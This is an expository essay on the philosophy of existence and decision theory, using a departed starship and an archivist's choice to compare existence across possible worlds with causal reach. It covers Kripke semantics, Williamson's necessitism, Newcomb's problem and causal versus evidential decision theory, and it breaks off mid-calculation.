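# Existence and causal reach in decision theory: predicates over possible worlds compared with what an agent can affect

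## What the question is and the notions it needs

Logicians usually treat existence as something that holds or fails at a possible world, a complete way things could be. Napoleon, for example, exists at some possible worlds and not at others. On a rival proposal, a thing exists only if some chain of causes and effects links it to us. Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among the acts open to it, distinguishes what a choice can change from what the agent has to take as given. These ideas developed in separate literatures, but they all bear on cases where someone must decide whether to take account of people they cannot affect.

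Suppose a ship left our galaxy long ago at nearly the speed of light. It is now so far away that no signal sent from now on, in either direction, will ever arrive. Does its crew still exist, and should they count in a decision that someone at home makes today?

The expansion of the universe is accelerating, which limits how far light can ever travel. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that a light signal leaving Earth now could eventually reach places that today lie up to 16.5 billion light years away. Once a ship keeping pace with light has covered s billion light years (in distances scaled to the present size of the universe), a new signal from either the ship or home can cover only 16.5 − s. A message from the ship can therefore reach home only if s is no more than 16.5 − s, so the last chance to report back comes at 8.25 billion light years. After the ship has stopped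 at 12 billion light years, new signals can cover only 4.5 billion, too little for a message in either direction. The trip takes more than twelve billion years, so "home" has to mean whoever then lives in our galaxy. These limits assume that the acceleration continues, as the standard cosmological model predicts.

Davis (2025) points out in *The Expanding Universe* that astronomers already see, by light emitted billions of years ago, galaxies whose present state no one here will ever observe. People at home could likewise keep receiving faint pictures of the ship's early voyage long after losing any chance of news about its present.

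In *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, the essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) asked whether launching such a ship would be worth the effort for the sake of colonists who could never send word back. He held that the colonists would exist, since well-tested laws imply it. One reader replied that existence is a relation between things and can lapse with distance.

### Worlds, acts and expected utility

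The crew's existence could matter to a decision at home that cannot affect them. Suppose the present crew were all born on the voyage and speak a language that nobody at home speaks any more. The only other trace of the language is a set of decaying recordings, held by an archivist at home who has enough money either to restore them or to fund a school. If the crew exist, the language is alive even without the recordings, but if the ship broke up before any of the present crew were born, the recordings are all that is left of it.

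A possible world is a complete way things could be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* introduces the notion by starting with a woman at her desk and widening the scene to her house, her city, the galaxy, and eventually a situation that includes everything. That situation is the actual world, and the other ways it might have gone are the other possible worlds. A proposition is the set of worlds where it is true. An act is something the agent can do, an outcome is the part of the result that the agent cares about, and a utility is a number measuring how much the agent prefers that outcome to others.

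Suppose the archivist values the language surviving anywhere at 8 and the school at 2. Two acts and two possible fates of the ship give four worlds.

| | The present crew exist | The ship broke up before their birth |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the recordings | w1: utility 8 | w2: utility 8 |
| Fund the school | w3: utility 10 | w4: utility 2 |

Each cell is a world because a complete way things could be must include what the archivist does. In the standard set-up, as *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) describes it, every world contains one definite choice by each agent. A real world would also settle many details that the example ignores. The proposition that the crew exist is the set {w1, w3}, and the proposition that the archivist restores the recordings is {w1, w2}. Decision theorists call a column a state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015)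 sets out the statistician Leonard Savage's framework, in which states are the features of the world that the agent does not control and is unsure about, and an act is a function from states to outcomes. The archivist picks only the row, because something else has already fixed the column.

The expected utility of an act is the average of its utilities, weighted by the probability of each state:

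EU(a) = Σ P(s) · U(a, s), summed over the states s.

If p is the probability that the crew exist, funding the school has an expected utility of 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p, while restoring the recordings has an expected utility of 8 whatever p is. The two are equal at p = 0.75, so an archivist who is 70 per cent confident that the crew exist should restore the recordings (8 against 7.6), and one who is 90 per cent confident should fund the school (9.2 against 8). The decision depends on whether the crew exist, even though neither act affects them.

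The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. If the archivist valued the language at 4 instead of 8, the four cells would read 4, 4, 6 and 2. Their ranking would not change, but the switch would now come at p = 0.5, and the school would be the better choice at 70 per cent confidence.

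A policy, written π, is a rule that fixes an act for every situation the agent might observe. Suppose the archivist may or may not find mould on the recordings when opening the vault. "Restore them if there is mould, otherwise fund the school" is one policy. With two possible observations and two acts, there are four policies. Choosing a policy means deciding in advance what to do in situations that may never come up. In many problems this doesn't change the act the agent finally performs, but it does when other people's actions or events in the world depend on what the agent would have done.

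### Three senses of existence across worlds

Talk of existence "over worlds" can express three separate claims, and ordinary English uses the same verb for all of them.

In the usual semantics, every world w has a domain D(w), the set of things that exist at w, and the existence predicate E!x is true at w exactly when x belongs to D(w). The crew belong to D(w1) and D(w3) but not to D(w2) or D(w4). None of this depends on which world is ours, so the crew exist at w1 even if the ship was in fact lost.

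The semantics marks one world in the set as actual, and a sentence is true without qualification when it is true at that world. Someone who says "the crew really do exist" is usually claiming both that a world has the crew in its domain and that this world is the actual one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Actualism* remark that some philosophers use "existence" for being of any sort and others for actuality alone. This difference in usage reflects a substantive dispute between actualists, who hold that everything there is exists at the actual world, and possibilists, who hold that there are also merely possible things, which exist only at other worlds. On the possibilist view, if the ship broke up, there is still such a thing as the crew that would have been born.

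An agent's existence can also depend on how that agent chooses. This doesn't happen in the archivist's case, since the archivist exists at all four worlds in the table. But suppose a founder brings a person into being only after forecasting that the person would keep a certain burdensome promise. Anyone whose policy is to break the promise never exists to deliberate. The domain D(w) records who exists at a finished world w, where every act and forecast is already settled. For a choice among policies, it is more convenient to use an existence function e(w, π), which gives whether, or how much, the agent exists in world w if policy π is followed. Here w must describe the world without specifying the agent's policy, as in "the founder forecasts accurately and acts on the forecast". In the founder's case, e(w, π) is 1 for the policy of keeping the promise and 0 for the policy of breaking it.

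### Reach and connectedness in a causal graph

The causal proposal needs a different sort of picture. A causal graph consists of variables, drawn as nodes, with an arrow from one to another when the first directly makes a difference to the second. Five nodes are enough for the departed ship:

- L, the launch;
- C, the present crew aboard the ship;
- M, the records of the launch that survive at home;
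- A, the archivist's act;
- R, the condition of the recordings.

The graph is C ← L → M → A → R. The launch (L) led to the crew (C) and to the records at home (M). Those records inform the archivist (A), who decides what happens to the recordings (R). No arrow runs from the archivist to the ship.

*Causal Diagrams* (Greenland and Pearl 2017) defines a path as any sequence of adjoining arrows, whichever way they point. A directed path follows every arrow from tail to head, and the variables it leads to are descendants of the one where it starts. The causal reach of an act is the set of its descendants, which for A contains only R. Two variables are causally connected if any path joins them, directed or not, so A is causally connected to all four other nodes.

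C is therefore connected to the archivist's act but out of its reach. The path from A to C goes back up two arrows, through M to L, and then forward down another. M and L are also out of reach, because they are past causes of the act. The crew are neither a cause nor an effect of the act, but they share the cause L with it.

The difference appears when someone intervenes on a variable. Assuming the ship met with no accident, each node takes the value 1 or 0 and each variable copies its cause: C = L, M = L, A = M and R = A. If L = 1, every variable is 1, which gives world w1 in the table, where the crew exist and the archivist restores the recordings. Intervening on A, in the sense of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), means replacing its equation with a fixed value and leaving the other equations unchanged. Setting A to 0 changes R to 0 but leaves L, M and C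 at 1, which gives w3, the cell directly below w1. An intervention on the act can therefore change the archivist's row in the table but not the column. An intervention on L would change every node in the graph, including the one for the crew.

That last fact explains why Yudkowsky's question and the archivist's differ. The colonists are effects of the decision to launch. A commenter on *Belief in the Implied Invisible* observed that the colony lies in the decision-maker's future light cone at the launch (the region that a signal sent then could reach), but that no later version of the decision-maker lies in the colony's future light cone. An act can reach people whom a later act in the same place cannot. Reach shrinks with time, and Ord estimates that about three galaxies permanently leave it each year.

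Connectedness is a far weaker condition, perhaps too weak to exclude much. If we add a sixth node to the graph, F, for a flood at the archive that damages the recordings, with an arrow from F to R, then the path A → R ← F connects the flood to the archivist's act. Greenland and Pearl class this path as closed because its two arrows collide at R, so learning about the act gives no information about the flood unless one already knows something about R. The path from A to C is open because it runs through a common cause, so the surviving records of the launch are evidence about the crew. Both paths count equally as connections. Ord describes events so distant that they share neither a past nor a future with us, and notes that a chain of causally linked places still joins any two locations. If any sort of chain is enough, nowhere in our expanding universe is disconnected from us, and the test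 excludes only things with no causal tie to that universe.

*The Fabric of Real Things* (2012), Yudkowsky's later statement of the causal view, relies on connectedness. It allows a speaker to trace causal links backwards as well as forwards. In its example, the speaker saw a shipyard, and the shipyard caused a ship that has since gone over the horizon. A crew that the archivist can no longer affect would pass this test.

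### The question

The question is whether a theory of choice should represent existence as a predicate, E!x, which is true or false of a thing at each world, or replace it with causal reach, a relation between the thing and the agent. Unlike E!x, causal reach requires an agent, an act and a time, so a notion of existence built on it would give different answers for the person at the launch and the archivist.

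They can also lead to different advice. Suppose an archivist is 90 per cent confident that the ship survived, and values a language only if people who exist speak it or recordings preserve it. If existing means belonging to the domain of the actual world, funding the school is still better, by 9.2 to 8. If existing means being within the archivist's causal reach, no speakers count as existing, whether or not the ship survived. Funding the school is then worth only 2, and restoring the recordings is better, by 8 to 2. If existing means being causally connected to the archivist, the crew count again because of the launch, and funding the school is again better.

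A replacement could also be more or less ambitious. Someone might offer a causal relation as an account of which claims about distant things can be true or false, or only as a rule about which things a decision-maker has to consider. An argument for the rule need not support the broader account. The archivist could agree that nothing done at home can affect the crew and still need to say what the 90 per cent is a probability of.

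## Existence as a predicate evaluated at worlds, from Frege to Williamson

In the early twentieth century, most philosophers would have objected to the existence predicate E!x because they held that existence is not a property of individual things. On their view, asking whether the ship's crew exist means asking whether anything fits a certain description.

Immanuel Kant argued for a version of this view while attacking the ontological argument, which defines God as a being with every perfection, counts existence as a perfection, and concludes that God exists. Kant objected that existence can't help to define a thing. In a passage from the *Critique of Pure Reason* quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Existence*, he argues that positing a thing adds nothing to one's concept of it, because otherwise what existed would be something more than what one had in mind. For example,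 calling an apple "red" describes it, but adding that the red apple exists doesn't seem to describe it any further.

Gottlob Frege built a similar idea into logic. On his analysis, "there is an F", written ∃xFx, means that the concept F has at least one instance. Ordinary concepts such as *fox* apply to objects, while existence is a higher-level concept that applies to other concepts. It applies to *fox* but not to *dragon*. "Dragons do not exist", or ¬∃xDx, is then a truth about the concept *dragon*, and does not require that there be dragons which lack existence. Frege wrote in 1884 that the ontological argument breaks down because existence is a property of concepts. This is the standard reading of Frege, though Rami disputes it in *Notions of Existence in Frege*.

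Bertrand Russell agreed, and had a further reason. If "Ronald McDonald does not exist" denied existence of an individual, the sentence would need an individual to be about, so there would be things that do not exist. Russell had accepted something like this in 1903, when he granted being to every possible object of thought, including numbers, chimeras and the Homeric gods, but reserved existence for actual objects in space and time. From 1905 he did without non-existent things by treating ordinary names as disguised descriptions. If "Ronald McDonald" is short for "the happy hamburger clown", the sentence means that it is not the case that exactly one thing is a happy hamburger clown. Russell saw no point in saying of a particular thing that it exists, since this would use "a predicate which could not conceivably be false".

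### The trouble with "Socrates might not have existed"

Russell's analysis gives the wrong result when a sentence is about what might have been. Suppose "Socrates" is short for "the philosopher who taught Plato and drank hemlock". "Socrates might not have existed" then means that there might not have been exactly one philosopher who taught Plato and drank hemlock. At a world where Socrates is a stonemason who never meets Plato, and nobody else fits the description, the analysis implies that Socrates doesn't exist, although he does. At another world, Socrates was never born and someone else taught Plato and drank the hemlock, so the analysis implies that Socrates exists there. It therefore assigns "Socrates exists" the wrong set of worlds, and so the wrong proposition. Saul Kripke pressed this objection against descriptive theories of names in general.

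A defender of Russell can move the description to the front of the sentence: exactly one philosopher taught Plato and drank hemlock, and *he* might not have existed. This gives the right worlds, but it applies "existed" to a particular man, a use Russell had ruled out.

Another repair adds "actually" to the description. At any world w, "Socrates does not exist" would mean that nothing in D(w) is the one philosopher who actually taught Plato and drank hemlock, where "actually" always refers to our world. This also makes the sentence true at the right worlds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scott Soames objects that if history had gone slightly differently, people would still have believed that Socrates was wise, but on this analysis they would have needed a belief about our world to do so. Even without that objection, the repair doesn't get rid of the existence predicate,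 because the new description is satisfied at w exactly when one particular man belongs to D(w), which is the condition for E!x.

### Salmon's definition

The predicate turns out to be definable with the tools that Frege and Russell themselves used. Nathan Salmon (1987), in *Existence*, takes "exists" to mean "is identical with something":

E!x := ∃y(y = x).

At a world w the quantifier ranges over D(w), so some y is identical with x exactly when x is in D(w). The definition therefore agrees with the use of E!x so far.

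Russell objected that such a predicate applies to everything. Salmon replies that a predicate for existence should, since one that left out any member of the domain would express something else. The predicate is also not trivial once we consider other worlds, because a thing that exists in this world may not exist in another. Salmon offers a new word, "schmexists", to anyone who still insists that the English word works differently. The formula defines the new word, and a philosopher can use it wherever others use "exists".

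Salmon also argues that we can refute the ontological argument without denying that existence is a property. If we define an "exiunicorn" as a unicorn that exists, it follows that *if* anything is an exiunicorn, it exists, but not that there are any. Definitions yield only conditional conclusions of this kind. The ontological argument fails because it relies on "the F is F" being true for every description, when logic guarantees this only if there is exactly one F. This seems right, and it removes the main historical motive for denying that existence is a property. *What Is Existence?* goes further and rejects the higher-order account even for general statements such as "Flying mammals exist", where it had seemed most plausible.

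### Names without existing bearers

Having a predicate for existence doesn't yet make it possible for Socrates to have failed to exist. Ordinary logic assumes that every name stands for something in the domain of quantification, and Sider (2016), in *On Williamson and Simplicity in Modal Logic*, shows how much follows from that. Write □ for "necessarily" and ◇ for "possibly", and let t be any name:

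1. t = t, because everything is identical with itself.
2. ∃y(y = t), because what holds of t holds of something.
3. □∃y(y = t), because theorems of logic are necessary.

Line 3 means that t necessarily exists, whether t is Socrates or a teapot.

Free logic blocks the step from line 1 to line 2. In classical logic, what is true of everything is true of t. The free version of the rule adds a condition:

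∀xφ(x) → (E!t → φ(t)).

What is true of everything is true of t *provided that t exists*. Likewise, φ(t) implies "something is φ" only with the additional premise E!t. The name "Socrates" can then remain meaningful when we describe worlds without him, and "Socrates might not have existed" becomes ◇¬E!s, which the logic allows to be true. The rule is more complicated, however, and philosophers who accept line 3 count this against the theory.

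### Kripke's semantics and a model with two worlds

In 1963 Kripke published a semantics in which different things can exist at different worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Possibilism-Actualism Debate* sets it out for the case where every world is possible relative to every other. With the relation of accessibility put back in, as in the textbook *Logic 2*, a model has these parts:

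- a set W of worlds, one of which plays the part of the actual world;
- an accessibility relation between worlds, where v is accessible from w if v counts as possible from the standpoint of w;
- a domain D(w) for each world w, which may be any set, even an empty one;
- an assignment that gives each name a referent from the domain of some world, and gives each predicate an extension at each world, the set of things it is true of there.

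Sentences are true or false relative to a world. The sentence Ft is true at w if the referent of t is in the extension of F at w. "Not" and "if" work as usual. ∃xφ is true at w if φ is true at w of at least one member of D(w), and ∀xφ is true at w if φ is true at w of every member of D(w). ◇φ is true at w if φ is true at some world accessible from w, and □φ is true at w if φ is true at every world accessible from w.

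A small example has two worlds, separate from the archivist's four. Each is accessible from itself and from the other, and one of them, w1, is actual.

| | w1 | w2 |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | {a, b} | {b, c} |
| Extension of F | empty | {c} |
| E!a | true | false |
| E!b | true | true |
| E!c | false | true |

E!a is true at w1 and false at w2, although Russell thought the existence predicate could never be false. ◇¬E!a is therefore true at w1, where a exists but might not have.

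The model also settles the fate of a principle named after Ruth Barcan Marcus, who introduced a version of it in 1946. The Barcan formula is

◇∃xFx → ∃x◇Fx.

In words, if there could have been an F, then there is something that could have been F. The first half is true at w1 because w2 is accessible and c, a member of D(w2), is F there. The second half is true at w1 only if a or b is F at some accessible world, since the quantifier at w1 ranges only over those two. Neither is F anywhere, so the second half is false and the formula fails at w1.

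For example, Jorge Bergoglio, who became Pope Francis, had no children but could have had some. If nobody could have had different parents, no one who exists could have been his child. So he could have had a child, although there is nothing that could have been his child.

The same model shows why the rule for names had to change. At w1, everything in the domain is necessarily not F, since a and b are F at neither world. Yet "c is necessarily not F" is false at w1, because c is F at w2. The classical rule would let us infer this falsehood from a truth. The free rule does not, because it also requires E!c, which is false at w1. Kripke was reluctant to revise the rules of quantification. He preferred to keep names out of the formal language and free variables out of its axioms. That preserves classical logic, but the sentence about Socrates can no longer be written using a name.

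The converse of the Barcan formula, ∃x◇φ → ◇∃xφ, also fails. Let φ be "x does not exist". The antecedent is true at w1, because a exists there but might not have existed. The consequent is false, because to exist at a world is to be in its domain, so no world's domain contains something that does not exist there.

Both principles hold if every world has the same domain. If both domains are {a, b, c} and the extension of F is unchanged, the quantifier at w1 ranges over c, which could have been F, so the Barcan formula is true. "Some world has some F" and "something is F at some world" are equivalent when the range of "something" never changes. But E!a, E!b and E!c are now true at both worlds, so nothing could have failed to exist. Each principle alone requires less than a constant domain. The Barcan formula requires only that moving to an accessible world never adds anything to the domain,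 and its converse requires only that moving never removes anything.

Kripke's rules allow F to be true of c at w1, where c does not exist, although he remarked that it would be natural to exclude this. "Serious actualists" exclude it because they think a thing must exist to have properties. John Pollock and Kit Fine replied that a thing absent from a world might at least have the property of non-existence there. E!x has the same truth values on either view.

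### What is c?

If w1 is our world, c does not exist, yet the description of the model lists c as a member of D(w2). This is harmless as mathematics, because any object, even a number, can stand in for c. It becomes a problem when someone offers the model as an account of what makes claims about possibility true.

Possibilists take the listing literally. They hold that there is such a thing as c, which isn't actual but could have been. On their view, Bergoglio's possible children make it true that he could have had a child, just as existing climbers make it true that someone could climb El Capitan's Dawn Wall without a rope. W. V. Quine mocked the view by asking how many possible men are standing in a doorway. Bernard Linsky and Edward Zalta answered that a merely possible man in the doorway is something that could have been a man and could have been in the doorway, but is neither. This answer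 avoids crowding the doorway but makes possibilia stranger, since almost nothing is true of them except what they could have been.

Actualists deny that there is any such thing as c, which to most people is common sense. They must then explain how "something is F" can be true at w2 when there is no c to make it true. One answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Robert Adams, is that a general claim can be true at a merely possible world without any particular instance being true there. If w2 had been actual, there would have been an instance, but as things are there is none. This answer preserves common sense but gives up a convenient rule of Kripke's semantics, that an existential sentence is true at a world only if some individual satisfies it there.

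Salmon's position lies between the two. He normally uses "everything" to mean everything that exists, as an actualist would, but he also names and describes things that do not exist. His example is Noman, the person who would have developed if a particular sperm cell from Salmon's father had fertilised a particular egg from his mother. Salmon holds that Noman can be the value of a variable and can have the property of not existing, and that this commits one only to Noman's suitability as a value, not to his existence. Serious actualists reject this because they hold that Noman, who does not exist, cannot have any properties. But Salmon's position does preserve what most people want to say, that existence is a property we have and might have lacked.

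### Williamson's necessary existents

Timothy Williamson rejects that last clause. He also thinks that the older dispute rests on an unclear word, because nobody has explained what being actual involves beyond simply being. Williamson (2010), in *Necessitism, Contingentism, and Plural Quantification*, puts a clearer question in its place: is it necessary that everything is necessarily something? Necessitism, the view he defends, answers yes:

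□∀x□∃y(y = x).

Contingentism is the denial of this, and Fritz (2023), in *Being Somehow Without (Possibly) Being Something*, notes that it has wide support.

According to necessitism, the constant-domain model is correct. A thing may be concrete in some worlds and not in others, but it exists in all of them. If someone had burned the wood before it became a table, the table would still have existed but would not have been concrete, as *Modal Logic as Metaphysics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains. Linsky and Zalta had defended a similar position in 1994. A possible child of Bergoglio is likewise something that could have been a child but is not one, and it has no body, mass or location.

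Williamson has a short argument for this surprising conclusion. Williamson (2002), in *Necessary Existents*, presents it as a proof of his own necessary existence, and Spencer, in *Unnecessary Existents*, states it for an arbitrary object o:

1. Necessarily, if o does not exist, the proposition that o does not exist is true.
2. Necessarily, if that proposition is true, it exists.
3. Necessarily, if that proposition exists, o exists.

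Together these premises imply that if o did not exist, o would exist, so o cannot fail to exist. An actualist can resist by distinguishing truth *at* a world from truth *in* it. A proposition can describe a world correctly, and so be true at it, even if the proposition would not have existed had that world been actual. The first premise is plausible when "true" means true at a world, and the second when it means true in one, so no single meaning supports both. If a proposition is defined as a set of worlds, truth at a world is just membership in the set, and the second premise is much less compelling.

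His other line of argument is harder to dismiss. Williamson (1998), in *Bare possibilia*, observes that the simplest and strongest sensible logic of quantifiers and possibility contains the Barcan formula and its converse. Sider examines a later version of the argument that adds quantification over properties. A strong logic of this sort should supply, for every condition one can write down, a property that things have at every world exactly when they meet the condition. Then for every object there will necessarily be a property of being that object. But if Socrates had never existed, what would have tied such a property to him and not to someone else? A contingentist can weaken the principle so that properties match conditions only within a single world, but this loses useful results, including the guarantee that any two properties have a conjunction that a thing has, at every world, exactly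 when it has both.

For the sake of a better logic, Williamson accepts that everything that could exist already does. Bricker (2014), in *Methodology of Modal Logic as Metaphysics*, complains of an explosion of possible brothers, all of whom actually exist. Williamson can reply that none of them is a person, and that ordinary opinion about who exists concerns only concrete things. Sider points out that some of these objects are also hard to tell apart. An unassembled knife can be identified by its particular blade and handle, but there could have been subatomic particles in addition to the actual ones, and nothing concrete distinguishes one of these possible particles from another. There may also be too many of these objects. Sider (2009), in *Williamson's Many Necessary Existents*, assumes that for any number, however large, there could have been that many things that are not sets. If everything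 possible already exists, no set is large enough to contain all the non-sets.

Sider accepts that Williamson's logic is simpler and stronger, but doubts that this is a reason to believe it. He points out that nobody would accept that all false statements are lies just because that makes for a simple theory of lying. He thinks simplicity is good evidence for theories about fundamental features of the world, and possibility may not be one of them. Williamson, in *Reply to Sider*, notes that they both favour choosing theories by broadly these standards in archaeology and criminology as well as physics. The first two don't deal in fundamental concepts, so Sider's restriction needs more defence than the example of lying provides. Still, we have to weigh the preference for simple theories against the strong conviction that we might never have existed, and the logic alone does not settle how much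 that conviction should count.

### The archivist's choice, and what no model contains

Necessitism does not change the archivist's decision. If it is true, every possible member of the crew exists at all four of the archivist's worlds, including those where the ship broke up. But the language is alive only if concrete people speak it, so the archivist can take the uncertain proposition to be that the crew are concrete, give it the same probability p, and compare 2 + 8p with 8 as before. The switch still comes at p = 0.75. The decision requires a predicate that differs between the two columns of the table, which can be existence for contingentists or concreteness for necessitists. Causal reach does not differ, because the crew are beyond the archivist's reach in both columns.

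Concreteness does involve causation. In 1837, Bernard Bolzano held that to be actual is to belong to the causal order, and Linsky and Zalta describe concrete things in much the same terms. But a thing meets this condition within its own world, so the crew can meet it without having any causal link to the archivist.

A Kripke model has no special place for agents or their acts. Suppose that in the example of w1 and w2, b is deciding whether to launch a ship. If the ship stays, a will be born at home, and if it leaves, c will be born aboard, so b can bring about either world. Now suppose that a storm settled whether the ship left, long before b was born. The domains are the same, F is true of the same things, and each world is still accessible from the other, because accessibility requires only that a world be possible, not that anyone can bring it about. The same model therefore fits both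 cases, although b has a choice between the worlds only in the first.

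## What a choice can change and what is held fixed: decision theory since 1954

Decision theorists distinguish worlds that an agent could bring about from worlds that are merely possible by sorting worlds into groups. A Kripke model does not make this distinction. Factors beyond the agent's influence determine which group contains the actual world, and the agent's act determines which world in that group is actual. The two columns of the archivist's table are groups of this kind. Decision theorists took several decades to work out how to define such groups in general, and determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature together settle everything that happens, still poses a problem.

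### States that acts cannot influence

The framework of states and acts used for the archivist comes from Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). It works only if the state does not depend on the act. Suppose the archivist can buy a fireproof vault, which lowers utility by 1, and the recordings add 8 if they survive the next ten years.

| | Recordings survive | Recordings are lost |
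|---|---|---|
| Buy the vault | 7 | −1 |
| Do not buy it | 8 | 0 |

Survival should not be treated as a state here, because buying the vault makes survival more likely. If it is treated as one, not buying is better by 1 in each column, so it seems that the archivist should save the money however likely a fire is. The same reasoning would rule out every precaution that costs money.

A follower of Savage has to find states that the purchase does not influence. Suppose the probability is 0.5 that the recordings would survive with or without the vault, 0.4 that they would survive only with it, and 0.1 that they would be lost either way. With these states, buying is worth 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × (−1) = 6.2, and not buying is worth 0.5 × 8 = 4.

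Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) makes this repair unnecessary. Jeffrey treats an act as a proposition, so that buying the vault is the set of worlds where the archivist buys it. An act then has a probability like any other proposition, and its value is a conditional expectation:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) · V(A & S), summed over the states S.

Here P(S | A) is the probability of S given A, or P(S & A) divided by P(A). If the recordings have a 0.9 probability of surviving given that the archivist buys the vault, and 0.5 otherwise, the original two columns again give 6.2 and 4. Any other way of dividing up the worlds would give the same totals, so Jeffrey doesn't need to ask what the agent controls. David Lewis, who presented a rival theory in *Causal decision theory* (1981), called Jeffrey's theory simple, elegant and powerful, and observed that it doesn't mention causal relations.

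### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers call Jeffrey's approach evidential decision theory, because P(S | A) reflects how strongly learning that one has done A supports S. An act is usually evidence for a result because it tends to cause that result. In 1969 Robert Nozick published a problem, devised by the physicist William Newcomb, in which an act is evidence for something it does not cause.

A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. Yesterday a predictor forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was that the agent would take one box. The forecast is 99 per cent likely to be right whichever choice the agent makes. If utility equals dollars, the evidential values are those that Boris Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, works out:

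V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(two boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

Evidential theory therefore favours one box by a wide margin. But the predictor has already acted, so the agent's choice cannot change what is in the opaque box. If q is the probability that the million is there, taking one box is worth 1,000,000q and taking both is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever q is. Evidential theory gives a different answer because it sets q to 0.99 for one box and 0.01 for two.

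Kment also describes an argument for taking both boxes that needs no calculation. An agent who could see into the opaque box would take both, whether it was full or empty, and someone who already knows what they would do with more information seems to have good reason to do it now. Defenders of taking one box reply that most people who do so leave as millionaires, while most who take both do not. Causal theorists accept this but think it is irrelevant, since each of the millionaires could have had $1,000 more. Functional decision theory also favours taking one box. Kocurek explains in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that agents using this theory consider what would follow if their decision procedure had a different output.

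### Lewis's cells

Lewis put causation into the theory by choosing a particular way to divide up the worlds. A dependency hypothesis, K, is a full specification of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on the agent's present acts. The utility of an act is

U(A) = Σ P(K) · V(A & K), summed over the dependency hypotheses K.

In Newcomb's problem, the opaque box is either full or empty. If it is full, taking it alone would yield $1,000,000 and taking both boxes would yield $1,001,000. If it is empty, taking it alone would yield nothing and taking both would yield $1,000.

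Each hypothesis is a proposition, and so a set of worlds. Exactly one is true at any world, so together they divide the worlds into non-overlapping cells. Each cell contains some worlds where the agent takes one box and some where the agent takes both. The agent's choice settles which kind of world is actual, but it cannot change which cell that world is in. If an act could change which K was true, K would have left out something that depends on the act, and so would not have been a full specification.

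Lewis's formula differs from Jeffrey's only in its weights. Jeffrey would weight each cell by P(K | A), which changes with the act, while Lewis uses P(K), which is the same for every act. *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (Elga 2021) describes both as rules for supposing that one performs A. On Lewis's rule, the agent keeps each cell's total probability fixed and moves all of it to the worlds in that cell where they perform A.

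The three improved states in the vault example are dependency hypotheses. So are the two columns in the archivist's original choice, one in which the crew exist and one in which they don't.

### What would happen if

Allan Gibbard and William Harper had published a similar theory in 1978, using counterfactual conditionals. The conditional A □→ O means "if the agent were to do A, the outcome would be O". The utility of an act A is the sum of P(A □→ O) · V(O) over all outcomes O. On the usual semantics, A □→ O is true at a world w if O holds at the world most like w among those where the agent does A.

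What counts as most alike depends on the conversation. In *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, McNamara uses Frank Jackson's example of Fred, who teeters on the edge of a tall building and then steps down. It seems true that Fred would have died if he had jumped. But someone who knows that he is not suicidal can reply that he would have jumped only if there had been a net, so he would have lived if he had jumped. That means reasoning backwards from the jump to an earlier cause. For decisions, causal theorists use the other reading, which holds the past fixed. The million then has the same probability of being in the box whichever act one imagines, and taking both boxes is again worth $1,000 more.

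When each act would lead to one definite outcome, a dependency hypothesis is a list of these conditionals, one for each act, and the two theories agree. They can disagree when chance is involved. If an act would set off a random process, there may be no particular outcome that *would* result, only several that might. *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* (Gallow 2024) explains that Lewis therefore assumed only that each act would give the various outcomes definite chances.

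Counterfactuals also distinguish making a difference to an outcome from causing it. In an example of Kment's, an agent and a woman named Mary each have a button. The first press of either button will lead a government department to improve the world the next morning, and later presses do nothing. The agent can press before eight o'clock, and Mary is certain to press shortly afterwards, whether or not her button still works. If the agent presses, that press will cause the improvement. But the world will improve anyway, so an agent who cares only about the improvement has no reason to choose either act over the other. Being within an act's causal reach is therefore not enough to make an outcome matter to a choice. Nor is it necessary, since the ship's crew are outside the archivist's reach and still affect which act is better.

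### When the past and the laws settle the act

Let H be a complete description of the world at some past time, and let L be the laws of nature. If the laws are deterministic, H and L together entail everything the agent does. A world where the agent acts differently must therefore have a different past or different laws. The difficulty, as Schwarz (2014) states it in *Decision-making under determinism*, is that the agent controls the act but not the past or the laws, even though the past and the laws together entail the act. If all the worlds in a cell shared the same past and laws, the cell would contain only one of the agent's acts, with no alternative to compare it to.

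Theorists have two standard ways to describe a world in which the agent acts differently. Lewis's account of counterfactuals keeps the past the same until shortly before the act, when a small "miracle" slightly violates our laws of nature. For example, a neuron might fire that did not in fact fire. Cian Dorr (2016) instead keeps the laws and allows the past to differ all the way back, though perhaps only in microscopic detail. The difference between these accounts does not matter in ordinary decisions, such as whether to carry an umbrella, because the agent does not care about a stray neuron or the ancient positions of a few particles.

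In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Arif Ahmed constructs a case in which Suzie must take one of two bets that Billy offers her on a proposition P. She raises her hand to take Bet 1 and lowers it to take Bet 2. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the laws of the actual world, determines that she now lowers her hand.

| | P is true | P is false |
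|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 (raise) | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 (lower) | +$1 | −$10 |

Suzie is certain of determinism. She also knows that she cannot affect what happened 10 million years before Christ, or what the laws are. If p is her probability for P, causal theory uses that same number for both acts:

U(Bet 1) = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

U(Bet 2) = p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

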